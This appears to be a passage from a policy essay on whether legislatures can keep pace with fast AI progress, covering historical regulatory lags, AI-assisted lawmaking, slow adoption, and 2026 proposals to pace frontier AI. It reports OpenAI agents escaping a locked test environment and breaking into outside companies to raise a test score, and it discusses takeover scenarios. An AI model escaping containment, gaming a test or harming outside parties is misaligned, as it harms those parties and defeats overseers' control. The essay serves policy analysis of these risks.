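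The hacking estimate looks too long. It starts in the mid-1960s, when people discovered how to make free calls by manipulating the telephone network, and ends with the American computer crime laws of the 1980s and a Secret Service crackdown in 1990. Those dates are 20 to 25 years apart. Telephone fraud also differed somewhat from breaking into computers.

The other two lags had not ended by June 2013, so their figures are minimums, and both have grown since. The European Union adopted rules for high-frequency trading in 2014, nine years after such trading began to grow rapidly. If the lag for self-driving cars was already more than six years in 2013, it was at least 17 years when Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024.

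The post infers from these cases that a takeoff lasting five years or more could escape meaningful political control, "especially if it avoids any obvious mistakes". One such mistake became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. More than a thousand AI workers petitioned the American government within a week, and company heads signed a voluntary accord at the White House ten weeks after the disclosure. Despite this quick political attention, Congress had still passed no law in response by early December, more than four months after the disclosure. This gives the post's inference some support, at least for the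 United States.

Institutions may have even less than half a decade to adapt. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until safety had improved. Many people doubt such forecasts. If this one is right, governments will have to rely mostly on powers they already hold, because even a three-year lag would be far too long.

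### Could AI speed up lawmaking?

AI might speed up government as well as research, though the argument so far assumes it speeds up only research. It can summarise evidence, draft bills and look for terms that opposing sides might accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build tools for advice and deal-making now, so that they are widely used before an intelligence explosion begins.

Some governments have started using AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would help write and revise its laws, and that it expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. A month later the British government reported that an AI tool had sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes as officials had. The Emirati figure is a forecast and the British trial covered only one step in making a rule, so neither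 shows whether the time from a breakthrough to a law has changed.

How much these tools could shorten the lag depends on what people spend the time doing:

new lag = old lag × (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is the share of the lag taken up by work that AI can help with, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose drafting and analysis take up a fifth of an 11-year lag (p = 0.2), and AI makes them ten times faster (s = 10). The lag falls to about nine years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the lag would be almost nine years. To cut the lag tenfold, AI would have to help with work that takes up at least 90 percent of it.

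In American aviation, drafting the law was a small part of the delay, and drafting it faster would not have settled the dispute over federal and state power. AI might have helped more in the first 17 years, before any national body said a law was needed, by collecting accident reports from local newspapers and showing officials a pattern.

The Emirates may benefit more than the United States from using AI to draft laws, because their cabinet doesn't have to win over a legislature that can block a bill. In a democracy, much of the delay comes from disagreement, and both sides can use AI. When the electricity companies fought the Public Utility Act in 1935, they had telegrams sent to Congress in other people's names. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and harder to detect.

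AI could also give regulators more to do. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that AI simulations could replace some animal tests and that more effective drugs would need smaller trials. But AI should also produce many more candidates, and he warns that they will overwhelm the system without reform. If ten times as many drugs arrived and agencies could examine only twice as many, the queue would grow even though each examination was quicker.

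Enforcement may be easier to accelerate than legislation. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's proposals, that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. Government inspectors could use similar tools. But Anthropic could change its own systems without asking anyone, whereas an inspector who finds a fault usually has to let the company dispute it.

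MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that even with superhuman advisers, the speed of human brains and institutional schedules will still limit good decision-making. Legislators could avoid that limit by letting AI make the decisions, but if a law is meant to keep people in control of AI, making it this way would give up some of that control.

### Slow adoption

Institutions might also slow the technology down. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but gradually, because people and organisations take time to adopt it.

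Like Grübler, they separate invention from the later stages. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay give language models as an example of a new method and AI code editors as a product built on it. Individuals then start making simple apps with the product, and much later people may come to expect custom software. A laboratory can speed up the invention of methods without speeding up this last stage.

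Invention and adoption can speed up by different factors, which changes the calculation. Suppose laboratories work ten times as fast but AI spreads through workplaces only twice as fast. An 11-year lag would then contain as much invention as 110 years at the earlier pace, but only as much adoption as 22 years. The adoption figure is the relevant one for a law on hiring software, because a better model doesn't affect job applicants until employers use it.

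In a note on Anthropic's figures for the pace of AI development, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task. He considers the bottleneck useful because it gives people chances to check what AI is doing.

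Old laws also slow adoption. When an agency is slow to approve a new drug, patients miss any benefit it would have had. But most software needs no approval, and ChatGPT spread around the world within months, before most governments had any law on chatbots.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical but says that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate its impact. A bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that some dangers don't depend on adoption. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July did so while taking a test, without any customer having to buy anything first. The speed of invention matters more than the speed of adoption for the risk of losing control of a system inside a laboratory.

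Gradual change does not guarantee that people will recognize its effects early, either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities. Their example is a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about the coming five years, which was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Lawmakers may therefore have more time than the laboratory figures suggest but still not know how to use it.

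In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says the "normal technology" view holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In his note, he suggests that regulators concentrate on AI that improves itself with no people involved, which he thinks would be more practical than limiting computing power.

### Slowing AI down

Lawmakers can reduce the relative lag by finishing sooner or by reducing the speed-up factor. The second approach gained a good deal of support in 2026, including from the companies that would have to slow down. Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI, partly for the sake of "societal structures", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). After the July break-ins,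 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", Axios reported.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz, who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so each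 may prefer a slower race but still keep up its own pace.

In September Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI development and then try to include authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks that even one or two extra years could now greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them to make AI safer. He also wants time for public deliberation.

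An extra year or two could be enough for a first rule, since Italy issued its first order on ChatGPT in four months and China had binding rules in under nine. It would be enough for a durable settlement only if that settlement were already close.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposes American laws that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and Parekh reports that it has also delayed training its next model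 by at least six weeks.

A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself. If building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four rounds of improvement a year, a 60-day wait six and a 14-day wait 26. Even with the 90-day wait, there could be 12 rounds during a three-year settlement lag. The rule wouldn't limit how much better each model was than the last, and older models could keep helping with research during the wait.

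Amodei's last proposal would do more to reduce the relative lag. The law would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or release a model beyond one until its safety measures had improved to match. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal on the same day. A threshold would stop the technology at a known point until the developer met the condition, whereas a waiting period lets it keep advancing while lawmakers deliberate. A slow regulator would therefore delay AI as it now delays drugs, and people would likewise wait longer for whatever good the next model could do.

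The main difficulty is that a law to slow AI must pass through the same legislature whose slowness it is meant to offset. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. State lawmakers have been quicker, but even they doubt that law alone will be enough. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to work together and called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

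A national law might also be too narrow. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States would lose its lead in a longer slowdown unless China slowed down too. International settlements have been among the slowest in the record. The treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in March 1970, a little over 31 years after the discovery of fission. The more hopeful precedent is the ban on most nuclear tests, which three nuclear powers agreed on within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis.

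David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators while start-ups can't, and that the plan would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rather rely on product liability than official approval.

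The worry about capture has some precedent in the 1920s, when large broadcasters asked for regulation and the new system forced many small stations off the air. By Parekh's account, though, Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which addresses much of the complaint about small models. But it also leaves a gap for small models that anyone can download and alter, which worry safety campaigners.

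Liability law already exists, so nobody has to wait for a new agency. It works best when an injured person can prove what caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. Neither condition would be certain to hold in the disaster Amodei fears most in the near term, a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The November essay partly meets this objection by calling for binding rules from Congress, though a company that helps to write those rules can still shape them in its favour.

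### Whether the past is a guide

Using past lags to predict the response to an intelligence explosion assumes that the cause of institutional delay stays the same when the cause of technical progress changes. There are good reasons to doubt this. In every earlier case, people made both the inventions and the laws, and no invention could do a legislator's work. The American lags also shrank partly because Congress came to accept that it should regulate national industries, a change unrelated to the speed of research.

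Even without a new cause, the curves are too uncertain for a precise forecast. The American series' prediction interval for the lag runs from under five months to 21 years. If technical change sped up tenfold, a lag in that range would span anywhere from about four to 210 years of progress at the old pace. The range of 30 to 110 years reflects only the choice between curves, so the real uncertainty is much wider.

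Another weakness of the estimate of 130 to 500 years for a tenfold fall is that it assumes lags shrink with calendar time. They might instead shrink as technology advances, because better communications help governments learn from one another and experience with one invention helps with the next. In that case, if technology advanced ten times faster, lags would fall tenfold in 13 to 50 years. That would still be too slow, because a century of progress would take only a decade.

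Narayanan's "unless and until" qualifies this argument as well as his own. People who expect AI to spread slowly because electricity did, and people who expect Congress to be slow because it was slow with railways, both assume that old patterns will continue. If self-improving AI breaks the first pattern, it may also break the second, but the two need not break together, because a company can let AI run its research without asking the public, while a legislature would need the consent of the people it governs before letting AI make their laws.

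Some laws in the record passed very quickly, though a fitted curve hides them. Parliament passed its first aviation Act nine days after the first questions about it, and required better brakes and signals 79 days after the Armagh disaster. In an emergency, legislators can already work at the speed that a factor of ten would require. But the aviation Act was a stopgap, and inspectors had been recommending the brakes and signals for years before Armagh. A government facing an intelligence explosion could act that quickly only on problems for which somebody had already worked out an answer.
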